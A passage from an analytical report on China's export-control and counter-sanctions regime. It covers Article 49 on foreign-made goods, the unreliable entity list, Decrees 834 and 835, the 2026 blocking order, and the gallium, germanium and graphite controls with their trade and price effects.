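Article 48 probably adds less power than its reputation suggests. In early 2020 Deming Zhao argued that China didn't need a retaliation clause because it could get the same result through its country risk ratings. Article 10 is even more direct, since it lets officials ban exports of controlled items to a country on security grounds without finding any abuse. Article 48 mainly provides a justification. It lets the government present a restriction as a countermeasure and blame the other side, instead of having to defend the decision on its own merits.

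### Article 49 and goods made abroad

The rule on foreign-made goods returned in Article 49 of the 2024 regulations, as Deming Zhao had predicted. It allows MOFCOM to require foreign companies to follow the regulations when they transfer certain items, outside China, to specific countries, organisations or individuals. There are three classes of items:

- dual-use items made abroad that contain specific Chinese dual-use items
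- dual-use items made abroad using specific Chinese technology or other dual-use items
- specific Chinese dual-use items themselves

The provision on Chinese content works like a de minimis rule without a threshold, and the provision on technology works like a foreign direct product rule. The last class covers resale, such as a Korean trader selling Chinese graphite to a customer in Vietnam. Geopolitechs gives the example of an electric car battery made in Mexico with Chinese graphite, and asks whether China could also control foreign chips made with its gallium or germanium. Under the wording of Article 49, China could control the battery or the chips, but only if they themselves counted as dual-use items. This condition is not very demanding, because the definition includes anything with civilian uses that also helps to increase military potential.

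The main difference from the American system is that Article 49 applies only once MOFCOM has chosen the items and told companies to comply. American rules apply abroad by default, so a manufacturer in Korea has to work out for itself whether its product contains too much controlled American content, even if BIS has never contacted it. Cui calls the Chinese approach "measured extraterritorial jurisdiction" and adds that China's list has just over 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 on the American one.

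The wording is also unusually loose. Geopolitechs points out that MOFCOM "may" require compliance and that companies must act with "reference to" (参照) the regulations, a term Chinese legislators use for matters that a law does not directly cover. In its view, this puts the controls somewhere between law and policy, with legal authority and plenty of flexibility.

This system is less burdensome than the American one for companies that MOFCOM does not target, but it is also less predictable. The American thresholds are public, so a manufacturer can redesign a product to stay below 25%, but it cannot plan for a Chinese threshold that has not been set. MOFCOM can also apply Article 49 to a single country or company, which makes it well suited to retaliation. Cui describes China's controls as non-discriminatory in principle, and they may be in a given case, but Article 49 does not require them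 to be.

China has a practical reason to use this power sparingly, because its leverage weakens as buyers adapt. According to Geopolitechs, other countries struggle to replace the technology behind the American rules, but over time they can rebuild the stages of production now carried out in China.

Article 49 also goes further than the law it implements. Article 2 of the law defines export control as covering transfers out of China and transfers by Chinese persons to foreigners. A Korean company that ships its own product from Korea to Vietnam is doing neither. The rule on resale can rely on the law's reference to re-exports, but the rules on foreign-made products have no such clear basis. The drafters may have noticed this problem, since the 2022 draft cited only the Export Control Law as its authority, while the final text cites that law "and other laws". CISTEC's comparison shows that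 the draft also had no equivalent of Article 49, so companies could not comment on it during the public consultation.

### Preparing to apply Chinese law abroad

The other laws probably include the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, which came out of a longer effort to apply Chinese law abroad. Cui traces that effort to October 2019, when a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for faster work on a legal system to support it. Two months later, the new draft of the Export Control Law dropped the rule on foreign-made goods. But the legislature's plan for 2020 specifically called for the law to have effect outside China, according to Zhao, Kang and Yin, and the final text included Article 44.

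The Foreign Relations Law added a more general legal basis. Article 32 calls for stronger enforcement of Chinese law in foreign-related matters, and experts quoted by Cui called it China's first clear statutory statement of why and when its laws apply abroad. Article 33 allows countermeasures against acts that harm China and violate international law or the basic norms of international relations. This standard is firmer than "abuse" because it refers to rules that other countries also recognise, although China still decides whether someone has broken them.

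MOFCOM first used Article 49 in October 2025, on rare-earth goods made abroad. A senior American official complained to the Financial Times that China could not have prepared such a complicated rule in the two weeks since the latest American restrictions, so it must have been planning it for some time. Cui agreed that China had long been preparing for controls of this kind, and found it strange that anyone in Washington was surprised. On both accounts, China did not acquire the power in response to the American restrictions, though they may explain when China used it.

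## Penalties for companies that cut off Chinese partners

Export licences give China power over companies that want to buy its goods, but not over companies that stop selling to Chinese customers on US government orders. In May 2019, shortly after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, MOFCOM announced a blacklist meant for such companies. *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020), a note by the American law firm WilmerHale, describes the plan as a countermeasure to US enforcement of export controls, particularly against Huawei.

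MOFCOM published the rules for this unreliable entity list in September 2020 and first used them in February 2023. China has since added several overlapping instruments, and in May 2026 it used one of them to order companies not to comply with American sanctions.

### The rules for listing a company

Under MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), a foreign company can be listed for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also be listed for cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese company, if doing so violates "normal market transaction principles" and causes serious damage. The provisions do not define those principles or specify whether a supplier violates them by obeying its own government, even though suppliers doing so prompted the list.

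A committee of government departments, with its office at MOFCOM, makes the decision. It can announce an investigation, during which the company may defend itself, but Article 8 lets the committee skip the investigation if it considers the facts clear. The committee must take into account the harm to China and to the Chinese company, and whether the foreign company followed internationally accepted trade rules.

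The committee can ban a listed company from trading with China or investing there, keep its staff out of the country and fine it. The provisions set no maximum fine. If the committee gives the company a deadline to change its conduct, the penalties start only once the deadline has passed. The committee must remove the company from the list if it complies and repairs the damage. Otherwise, the committee can decide whether to remove it. A Chinese company that needs to trade with a listed one can apply for permission.

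### From arms makers to a chip analyst

In February 2023, MOFCOM put the first two companies on the list, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon Missiles & Defense, for selling arms to Taiwan. It banned them from trade with China and from new investment there, and fined each company twice the value of its Taiwan arms contracts since September 2020. The fines were huge, but the companies had little business in China from which MOFCOM could collect them. The trade ban mattered more in practice because weapons contain Chinese materials. Feng and Wang (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood, warn that exporters are also barred from supplying listed companies through third countries.

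MOFCOM added three more American defence companies to the list in May 2024 and 17 in January 2025, also over Taiwan. None of these companies was listed for cutting off a Chinese customer. In practice, MOFCOM was using the list's first ground to impose political sanctions.

MOFCOM first used the second ground on 4 February 2025, the day new American tariffs took effect. It listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, accusing both of discriminating against Chinese companies and interrupting normal business with them. It had been investigating PVH since September 2024 for allegedly boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. American law bars imports of goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they were made without forced labour, so PVH had a strong legal reason to avoid the cotton. MOFCOM specified no penalties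 for PVH when it listed the company, and PVH kept its Chinese shops open.

Illumina fared worse. In March 2025 MOFCOM banned it from exporting sequencing machines to China, a market that provided about 7% of its revenue, and the company announced $100 million in cost cuts. Chinese laboratories could buy from a domestic rival, MGI, so the ban hurt China less than a similar one on chipmaking equipment would have.

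China listed the next large group, 11 American companies that were mostly drone makers, on 4 April 2025, again citing Taiwan. This was two days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs. China later suspended the penalties. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension by two months from 10 November 2026, to carry out an agreement reached in trade talks with Washington. Under the provisions, a company gets off the list by correcting its conduct, but these companies got relief because of a deal between two governments, which suggests that China was using their listing at least partly as a bargaining chip.

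On 9 October 2025, the day it issued Notice 61 on rare-earth goods made abroad, MOFCOM listed 14 foreign entities. They included anti-drone companies, a security conference and TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. MOFCOM accused the entities of cooperating militarily with Taiwan, making malicious remarks about China or helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. News had emerged days earlier that TechInsights had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's AI chips.

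MOFCOM barred people and organisations in China from doing business with TechInsights, including giving it data. TechInsights can still buy Huawei products elsewhere and take them apart, but it loses Chinese customers and sources. MOFCOM apparently penalised it for providing information that helps governments enforce chip controls, even though it had not cut off any Chinese company's supplies. Location verification would provide the same kind of information.

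By October 2025 MOFCOM had not listed Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA or ASML, although all four had stopped supplying some Chinese chipmakers because of export controls. Chinese chip factories still needed their machines, parts and maintenance. China has told foreign companies that it "exercises prudence" and lists only a "very small number of firms", according to *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), a note by Debevoise, another American law firm. Much of that prudence probably reflects China's dependence on such suppliers, because the list works best against companies that China can do without.

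### Decree 834 on supply-chain security

In April 2026 the State Council issued two decrees that rank above MOFCOM's rules. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few entirely new legal concepts in them and describes them mainly as organising and expanding powers that China had built up since 2020. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, linked the decrees' timing to the war involving Iran and an American threat to punish Chinese banks that handled Iranian oil money. It argued that Chinese companies now suffered from other countries' conflicts as well as from direct attacks.

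The first of the two, Decree 834, took effect on 7 April. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* shows that much of the decree concerns China's own weak points. Officials must list key sectors, monitor their supplies and build reserves, much like Xi's 2020 instruction to fix weak points.

Articles 14 and 15 apply to foreigners. Article 14 lets China ban trade or charge special fees when a foreign government violates international law by imposing discriminatory restrictions on China's supply chains. It brings back the discrimination test from the 2017 draft of the Export Control Law. It is also broader than Article 48 of that law, which allows retaliation only against foreign export controls.

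Article 15 applies to foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese partners or discriminate against them. The unreliable entity list requires serious damage to a Chinese company, but under Article 15 a threat of substantial harm to China's supply chains is enough. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) treats discrimination and supply-chain harm as separate grounds for an investigation. But MOFCOM's later rules put both in a single sentence that ends with the harm, so officials probably have to find harm or a threat of it in every case. This gives companies little protection because the same officials decide what counts as a threat.

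Those rules, in MOFCOM's *Notice 24* (2026), set out how an investigation works. A Chinese company can submit evidence against a foreign supplier, or MOFCOM can open an investigation on its own. MOFCOM can send questionnaires, hold hearings and inspect sites, including sites abroad unless the host country objects. If the supplier does not cooperate, MOFCOM can decide based on the information it already has. It can end the case if the supplier reverses its decision or reaches a settlement. Feng and Wang note that the procedure borrows from anti-dumping cases but leaves out their fixed time limits, so a supplier could remain under investigation indefinitely.

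The penalties resemble those of the unreliable entity list and can extend to other companies that the supplier controls or helps run. Feng and Wang emphasise that a ban on exports to a penalised company depends on its conduct, not on the goods. The ban could therefore cover everyday products such as cardboard boxes, not only materials such as gallium that ordinary Chinese export controls can restrict.

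### Decree 835 on foreign extraterritorial rules

Decree 835, published on 13 April 2026, targets the foreign rules themselves. The State Council calls them "unlawful" in the decree's English title, while most translators prefer "improper". The Chinese word, 不当, is closer to "improper", which can describe a measure that breaks no law.

The Ministry of Justice leads the assessment of whether a foreign measure is improper. Under Article 6 of the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026, bilingual text), it considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or Chinese companies. It can also consider "other factors". Nobody may carry out a measure that the ministry has identified as improper, or help to do so. Chinese citizens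 and organisations can apply for an exception. Debevoise thinks the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies can apply too, but not the foreign companies themselves.

The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or help carry out improper measures. The possible penalties, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, include asset freezes and limits on access to Chinese data, neither of which is specified for the unreliable entity list. Debevoise notes that "promote" could cover lobbying. An American chip company that urged Congress to tighten controls on a Chinese rival might therefore be listed even if it had never refused an order.

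### The first blocking order

China issued its first order against complying with American sanctions under MOFCOM's older Blocking Rules, which date from January 2021. These rules apply when a foreign state wrongly stops Chinese companies from trading with a third country. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* explains the procedure. Chinese companies affected by such a measure must report it to MOFCOM within 30 days. A group of departments then assesses the measure, and MOFCOM can order companies not to recognise, enforce or observe it. Companies can ask for an exemption. A Chinese company that loses money because someone else obeyed the foreign measure can sue for compensation.

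For more than five years MOFCOM issued no such order. On 24 April 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, which processes roughly 400,000 barrels a day, accusing it of buying Iranian oil. Hengli denied any trade with Iran. *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China's 'teapot' refineries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that four days later the Treasury was preparing to tell banks to keep a greater distance from China's independent refineries. MOFCOM issued its order on 2 May, covering the US sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners.

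The order applies to everyone in China, including foreign companies' subsidiaries. A foreign bank's Shanghai branch breaks Chinese law if it freezes Hengli's account, but risks American penalties if it processes Hengli's payments. MOFCOM can fine a company that disobeys, although the Blocking Rules do not specify amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

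Article 19 of Decree 835 leaves restrictions on China's trade with third countries to existing rules on that subject, and the Iranian oil case involves exactly that kind of restriction. This is a simpler explanation for MOFCOM's choice of the 2021 rules than Debevoise's view that MOFCOM showed restraint by not using Decree 835, which may apply more widely abroad.

After the order, refiners, traders and port officials told S&P Global that they still expected Washington to put financial pressure on them. On 15 May, after meeting Xi in Beijing, Trump said he would decide within days whether to ease the sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He May Remove Some Iran-Linked Sanctions on China* (2026). In mid-August, The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil* still described the sanctions and gave no sign that he had lifted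 them. The order may have helped get the refineries onto the summit agenda, but there is little evidence that it made banks less afraid of the Treasury.

Beijing has also used Decree 835, and Debevoise notes that it took only a month to do so. On 15 May the Ministry of Justice declared that the European Union had exercised improper jurisdiction in its subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The dispute was over information rather than sanctions, as the European Commission had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. In August MOFCOM used a different law, the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, to penalise an American compliance-testing company for helping the US telecommunications regulator act against Chinese companies.

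Chinese companies have also gone to court. In February and March 2026 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million plus interest. The banks had not completed its payments to a Hong Kong oil trader that the US government later sanctioned. Morrison Foerster reports that courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were still pending when it wrote. If Haiyue wins, other Chinese companies will have reason to sue without waiting for their government to act.

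MOFCOM has not always responded to US sanctions with a blocking order. When the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba in November 2026, MOFCOM condemned the decision and reserved the right to respond, but its statement did not announce a blocking order.

### A supplier caught between Washington and Beijing

Suppose a Japanese company makes vacuum pumps for chip factories and has a subsidiary in Suzhou that sells and repairs them. The pumps fall under an American foreign direct product rule. BIS tells the company that it needs a licence to supply a Chinese chipmaker, then refuses to grant one. The company stops deliveries and tells the subsidiary to stop repairs.

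MOFCOM could put the company on the unreliable entity list straight away, because it has cut off a Chinese customer and, if production stops, has probably caused serious damage. The company could argue that obeying a binding rule is normal commercial behaviour, but the provisions don't make this a defence. If listed, the company could lose its other Chinese customers and its Chinese suppliers.

The chipmaker could also ask MOFCOM for an investigation under Decree 834. Debevoise thinks China could use Article 15 against companies that refuse sales because of foreign export controls. Steptoe sees a similar risk for companies that end contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The supplier would have a chance to settle by resuming deliveries, but doing so would violate the American rule.

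The Blocking Rules could apply because an American rule is stopping trade between China and Japan. But the May 2026 order covers only the sanctions on the five refiners, so MOFCOM would have to issue a new one. The new order would bind the Suzhou subsidiary directly, but not its parent in Japan. The chipmaker could then sue over its losses. If the pump maker were American, the Blocking Rules would not apply, because the United States would be restricting its own trade with China.

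Decree 835 would fit the American case better because it does not require a third country. The Ministry of Justice would first have to identify the chip rule as improper. Anyone who then followed the rule could face a lawsuit, and a foreign company could end up on the Malicious Entity List. Under Article 19, the Japanese company's case would probably go back to the Blocking Rules. Under either instrument, the Suzhou subsidiary could seek an exemption from the Chinese authorities while its parent kept asking BIS for a licence. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, similarly suggests that companies caught by the refinery order can apply to either MOFCOM or the US Treasury.

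Even without a blocking order, the chipmaker could sue the subsidiary under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Haiyue sued the banks. It would have to persuade a court that the American rule was a discriminatory restriction and that the subsidiary had helped carry it out.

The subsidiary is most at risk because its staff and bank accounts are in China. Debevoise warns that people who defy measures under Decree 834 may be unable to leave the country. The parent's best protection is probably the chipmaker's need for its pumps. If MOFCOM bans the company from China, every other Chinese factory that uses the pumps also loses its supplier. The parent loses this protection once a Chinese manufacturer can make equally good pumps.

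### China's distinction between proper and improper jurisdiction

These instruments allow China to punish a company for obeying an American extraterritorial rule, yet Article 49 of the 2024 dual-use regulations allows MOFCOM to issue similar rules. Officially, China opposes only unjustified jurisdiction. China Daily, a state newspaper, says the government is targeting the "abuse" of unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction. In Article 4 of Decree 835, China claims a right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection to China, on the basis of its own laws, treaties or reciprocity.

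Like China, the European Union and the United States oppose some foreign restrictions while applying some of their own rules to foreign companies. The European Union has had a law against complying with certain American sanctions since 1996. The United States penalises American companies that join certain foreign boycotts, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, but threatens foreign companies that ignore its sanctions. A government can reasonably think some extraterritorial rules are justified and others are not.

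China's tests do not clearly separate its rules from the American ones. If Chinese technology gives China an appropriate connection to a magnet made in Korea, American technology should give the United States the same connection to a chip made in Taiwan. MOFCOM offered a stricter standard when it defended the blocking order, saying that China opposes unilateral sanctions that lack UN authorisation and have no basis in international law. But China's unreliable entity list also lacks UN authorisation. The remaining test is harm, and Article 6 covers only harm to China.

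Reciprocity is a better defence. China can argue that Washington established the practice and that China may do the same until Washington stops. This makes the Chinese rules consistent as countermeasures, but it means that China objects to facing extraterritorial rules without being able to answer them, rather than to such rules in themselves. Article 4 also allows China and another state to settle the matter by treaty or consultation when both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, so Chinese law leaves room for a foreign extraterritorial rule that Beijing has helped to negotiate.

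## Gallium, germanium and graphite, 2023 to 2024

On 3 July 2023, nine months after the United States blocked sales of advanced AI chips to China, MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. It added graphite in October. Formally, these controls treated every country alike. In December 2024 MOFCOM issued a notice that named the United States, but by then Chinese customs had recorded no direct shipments of gallium or germanium to American buyers for more than a year.

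### The licences of July 2023

MOFCOM's Notice 23, issued jointly with the customs authority, took effect on 1 August 2023 and covers eight gallium items and six germanium items. The gallium items are the metal and compounds such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, often including wafers and scrap. The germanium items include the metal and the dioxide and tetrachloride used in optical fibre. Finished chips are not on the list, so a Chinese factory could still export phones containing gallium arsenide amplifiers without a licence.

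The notice cites the Export Control Law, the Foreign Trade Law and the Customs Law, and the only reason it gives is to safeguard national security and interests. It does not mention foreign chip controls, but *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a Swedish study of the mineral controls' effects on markets, describes the licences as China's first significant response to the American rules of October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan had joined those rules in March 2023.

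Besides the usual end-user certificate, an exporter has to submit the contract, a technical description or test report, and background on the importer and the end user. Wachtmeister notes that observers immediately saw how much MOFCOM could learn from these documents. Stockpiling is one of the easiest ways for buyers outside China to adapt, but the paperwork made it hard because a dealer who wants to hold gallium in a warehouse has no end user to name. The 2025 edition of Schnebele's gallium summary gives this as the reason those buyers struggled to rebuild their stocks.

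Many analysts thought China had held back. Fortune (2023) quoted Bernard Dahdah of the French bank Natixis, who called the controls "a first warning shot" and pointed out that China could do more damage with other metals.

### The graphite order of October 2023

The United States tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023. Three days later MOFCOM and the customs authority published a notice on graphite, which took effect on 1 December. It covers artificial graphite that meets thresholds for purity, strength and density, and natural flake graphite and its products, including the spherical graphite used in battery anodes. The legal basis and the official reason were the same as for gallium and germanium.

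MOFCOM presented the order as a tidying-up of the temporary controls that China had kept on graphite since 2006. According to China Services Info (2023), the ministry kept controls on the three most sensitive items, lifted them on five others, such as furnace electrodes, and notified the relevant countries in advance. It also said that the order did not target any country (Zhu and Zhong, 2023).

The law firm Hogan Lovells's comparison of the old and new lists (2023) largely supports this account, though the new entry for natural graphite looks wider. It covers flakes, while the two entries it replaced covered only expanded graphite and surface-treated spherical graphite. MOFCOM is very unlikely to have reviewed 17 years of controls in three days, so the American rule probably did not prompt the whole order, but it may well have determined when MOFCOM announced it.

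Restricting graphite is also an odd response to a chip rule, because graphite's main strategic use is in batteries. Wachtmeister suggests that China may have used its mineral controls partly to influence the European Union's decisions on electric car tariffs, which would help explain the choice.

Some of the disruption that followed was unintended. A Chinese technical paper on identifying graphite exports reports that shipments got stuck across the country because customs officers had no test standard for deciding which products the order covered. Exporters also had to renew their licences every six months, according to the IEA's *Announcement on the Optimisation and Adjustment of Temporary Export Control Measures* (2024). A fall in exports just after a new control is therefore weak evidence that Beijing was refusing licences.

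### Notice 46 and the United States

In August 2024 MOFCOM announced that exporters would need licences for antimony, a metal used in semiconductors and munitions. On 2 December the United States announced another package of controls on chipmaking. MOFCOM replied the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which took effect immediately.

The notice's first clause prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. Under the second, MOFCOM will in principle not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) to the United States, and will check the end users and end uses of graphite more strictly. MOFCOM suspended the second clause in November 2025 and most recently extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, but the military ban remains in force, according to Global Times' *China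 extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The final paragraph of Notice 46 makes anyone in any country liable for passing Chinese-made items to Americans in breach of these clauses. Thomson Reuters observes that Chinese export rules had not previously contained such a broad ban on re-export. This ban is still narrower than the rules on foreign-made goods that Article 49 of the dual-use regulations permits. A Japanese trader who sold Chinese gallium to a chipmaker in Texas would clearly violate the notice, but it is less clear that a Japanese company would violate it by selling the chipmaker wafers it had made from Chinese gallium.

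Of the mineral controls up to 2024, Notice 46 comes closest to the deterrent Xi described in 2020. A foreign government had deliberately cut off supplies to China's chip industry, and China responded by cutting off materials for making chips. But the notice's stated reasons are national security and non-proliferation, as in an ordinary export control. It does not describe the controls as a countermeasure or cite Article 48 of the Export Control Law, which allows reciprocal measures.

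Traders doubted that the notice would make much difference. One told Fastmarkets (*China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*) that China had "just officialized something that they were already doing", and European prices barely moved. Wachtmeister likewise finds that the United States and the Netherlands faced complete bans in practice before any official one. Japan had joined the same chip controls but received about 8 tonnes of Chinese gallium in January and February 2025, according to Jennings and Nurmamat (2026). China was apparently punishing some of the countries that restricted chipmaking equipment more harshly than others.

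The traders were probably wrong about germanium. American imports of germanium metal rose from 14 tonnes in 2022 to 22 tonnes in 2023 and stayed at 21 tonnes in 2024, even though direct shipments from China had stopped. Imports fell to about 7 tonnes in 2025, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. Dealers in third countries had most likely been supplying American buyers until the notice made it risky to resell Chinese metal. China was also exporting less germanium to everyone by then, so the resale ban does not explain the whole fall.

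### Exports and prices

The figures below come from Tolcin for germanium and Schnebele for gallium. Those for American trade and consumption in 2025 are estimates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's germanium metal exports, January to September | 36.7 t | 18.8 t | 7.5 t |
| European price of germanium metal, per kg | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |
| US imports of germanium metal | 22 t | 21 t | 7 t |
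| US imports of gallium metal | 11.4 t | 11.0 t | 25 t |
| Average price of those gallium imports, per kg | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| US gallium consumption | 17.8 t | 18.7 t | 19.0 t |

China's germanium exports fell by almost 80% in two years. The 2023 figure may be unusually high because buyers had a month's warning to stock up before the controls began. Russia was the largest customer in 2025, taking 28%.

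Gallium exports fell further in 2025, when China exported 94% less unwrought gallium than in 2024, according to Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. That figure and the 8 tonnes that Japan received in early 2025 probably cover different product categories. If they covered the same goods, China would have exported more than 130 tonnes in 2024, not far below its net exports of gallium in every form before the controls. By the spring of 2026, China was exporting very little gallium metal. In May it exported 6 tonnes, all to Japan, as Nurmamat (2026) reported in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*.

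Gallium prices at first rose inside China too, from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. Prices outside China then rose faster. In Rotterdam, gallium cost $470–550 in December 2024. By July 2025, European buyers were paying $850–900, according to Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025). In April 2026, the price outside China reached a record $1,850. Hart and Funaiole report that Chinese prices held steady over the same period. The purest gallium cost even more, about $2,350 in Europe in May 2026, according to SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026).

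This gap benefits Chinese manufacturers that use gallium, and Wachtmeister says one purpose of the controls is to make materials cheaper in China. Schnebele's figures are consistent with that. China's primary gallium production rose from 839 to about 900 tonnes in 2025 while its exports collapsed, so producers must have sold more at home or added to their stocks.

Graphite exports were less affected than gallium and germanium exports. Wachtmeister finds that exports of every mineral he examined fell at least temporarily, but he reports the steepest lasting falls and price rises for gallium, germanium and antimony. Sinolytics, a German consultancy, finds that exports of some controlled materials barely fell and others recovered quickly, while gallium and germanium exports repeatedly collapsed and revived. It concludes that how strictly China enforces a control now matters more than whether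 one exists.

### The estimate of American losses

In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), the US Geological Survey (USGS) models how much a complete cut-off could cost the United States. It assumes that China stops all its net exports of both metals, to every country, for a year. In 2022 those exports came to 159 tonnes of gallium, out of world production of 638 tonnes, and 35 tonnes of germanium, out of 210.

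The model first works out the new price outside China. Stocks cover part of the loss, and a higher price closes the rest of the gap, because other producers make more and users buy less. For gallium, USGS estimated from past data that a 10% price rise increases supply by about 4% and reduces demand by about 5%. If *r* is the new price divided by the old one, and *s* is the share of supply outside China that disappears after buyers have drawn on stocks, then:

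*s* = *r*^0.40 − *r*^(−0.53)

If China cut off exports completely, the price of gallium would rise to about 2.6 times its previous level, and the supply outside China would fall by 39.5%. The price of germanium would rise by only 26% and its supply would fall by 5.5%, because other countries produce and store more of it. Stocks alone could replace 58% of China's germanium exports.

The model then assumes that American users lose the same proportion of their supply as other users outside China. It traces the loss through tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another, and calculates the smallest change to existing economic activity that keeps gallium and germanium use within the available supply. Only the part of an industry that uses the metal has to shrink directly.

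USGS estimates the loss to American GDP at $3.1 billion for gallium, $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion for both together. The combined loss ranges from $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions are. The gallium loss is 0.013% of GDP, but about 200 times the $15 million that the United States spent on imported gallium metal in 2025. Higher prices account for 6% of the gallium loss, and nearly all the rest comes from lost production of chips and other products.

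The estimate is too low in some respects, because the model leaves out foreign-made devices that might stop arriving if their makers also lack gallium, and treats metal, oxide and high-purity crystals as interchangeable. The estimate may be too high in other respects, because the model assumes that customers cannot switch technologies, for instance from wireless equipment to optical fibre. The most doubtful assumption is that producers elsewhere can quickly restart idle gallium capacity. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016, and Schnebele records no output from any of them in 2025.

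### What buyers have lost so far

Gallium exports fell in 2025 nearly as far as in the cut-off that USGS modelled. By April 2026 the price had more than tripled since the start of 2025, a larger rise than the model predicted. But American gallium consumption did not fall in 2025, so the consumption figures for that year show no sign of the lost production that makes up most of the estimate. American buyers more than doubled their imports of gallium metal, and paid only about $5 million more than the same quantity would have cost at the 2023 price.

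Hart and Funaiole trace most of the replacement metal to Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, where companies recover gallium from chipmaking scrap. China's share of American imports fell from about 38% in 2022 to under 5%. Some of the apparent increase may be the same metal counted more than once as companies move it across the border between their own plants. Some may also be smuggled metal. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries. But so little gallium left China officially that legal rerouting cannot have supplied much of the total.

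Buyers also benefit from needing only small quantities. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that a THAAD missile defence battery needs roughly 77 kilograms of gallium. Even at the record price, that would cost only about $140,000, and it would be easy to hide or store.

The harm is clearer for wafers and germanium. American imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter in 2025, although they had already dropped by more than half between 2022 and 2023. After the partial suspension of Notice 46, AXT, which makes these wafers in China, reported that it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had received none for American customers. American imports of germanium metal and dioxide together fell from about 32 to 24 tonnes. According to S&P Global, American manufacturers in an industry survey described "acute" shortages, particularly of germanium. The United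 States has a strategic reserve of germanium but none of gallium.

The controls have hurt particular companies, but there is little sign yet of a loss to the American economy on the scale of the USGS estimate. The 2025 figures may make the gallium supply look more secure than it is, because the scrap that replaced Chinese metal comes from factories that originally used Chinese metal. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, already says that a shortage of scrap is limiting its growth.

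### New supply outside China

In 2023 analysts told Fortune that other countries might produce more gallium and germanium if Chinese restrictions pushed up prices. Prices have since risen sharply, but Schnebele records primary gallium production outside China in 2025 only in Japan (3 tonnes) and Russia (6 tonnes). Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste. Hart and Funaiole think the American-backed projects, at home and abroad, will probably not reach full capacity before mid-2027.

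Germanium has more potential sources. USGS reports that in late 2023 the operator of a plant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said it could supply 30% of the world's germanium from old smelter waste, though it was unclear whether production had begun. In Tennessee, the metals company Nyrstar was considering a $150 million project at its Clarksville zinc smelter that it believed could meet up to 80% of American demand for gallium and germanium. But a Tennessee mine that supplied the smelter with germanium-bearing ore suspended operations in November 2023, three months after China's controls took effect, which reduced American germanium production.

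The United States is also building a $12 billion mineral stockpile called Project Vault. Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases could worsen the gallium shortage because the market is already tight. Private investors, by contrast, face the risk of falling prices. A plant that is profitable at $1,850 per kilogram could fail if MOFCOM started approving licences freely and Chinese gallium returned to the market at near its domestic price.

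## The rare-earth licences of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, including 34% on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced a matching tariff, and MOFCOM and the customs authority began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and some of the magnets that contain them. By early June factories in Europe were running short of magnets, and American officials were negotiating over their own export controls to restore supplies.

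### Licences for every destination

MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) requires licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It applies to the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, and the plates and tubes (called targets) that factories use to deposit thin films. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets, but covers neodymium magnets only if they contain terbium or dysprosium.

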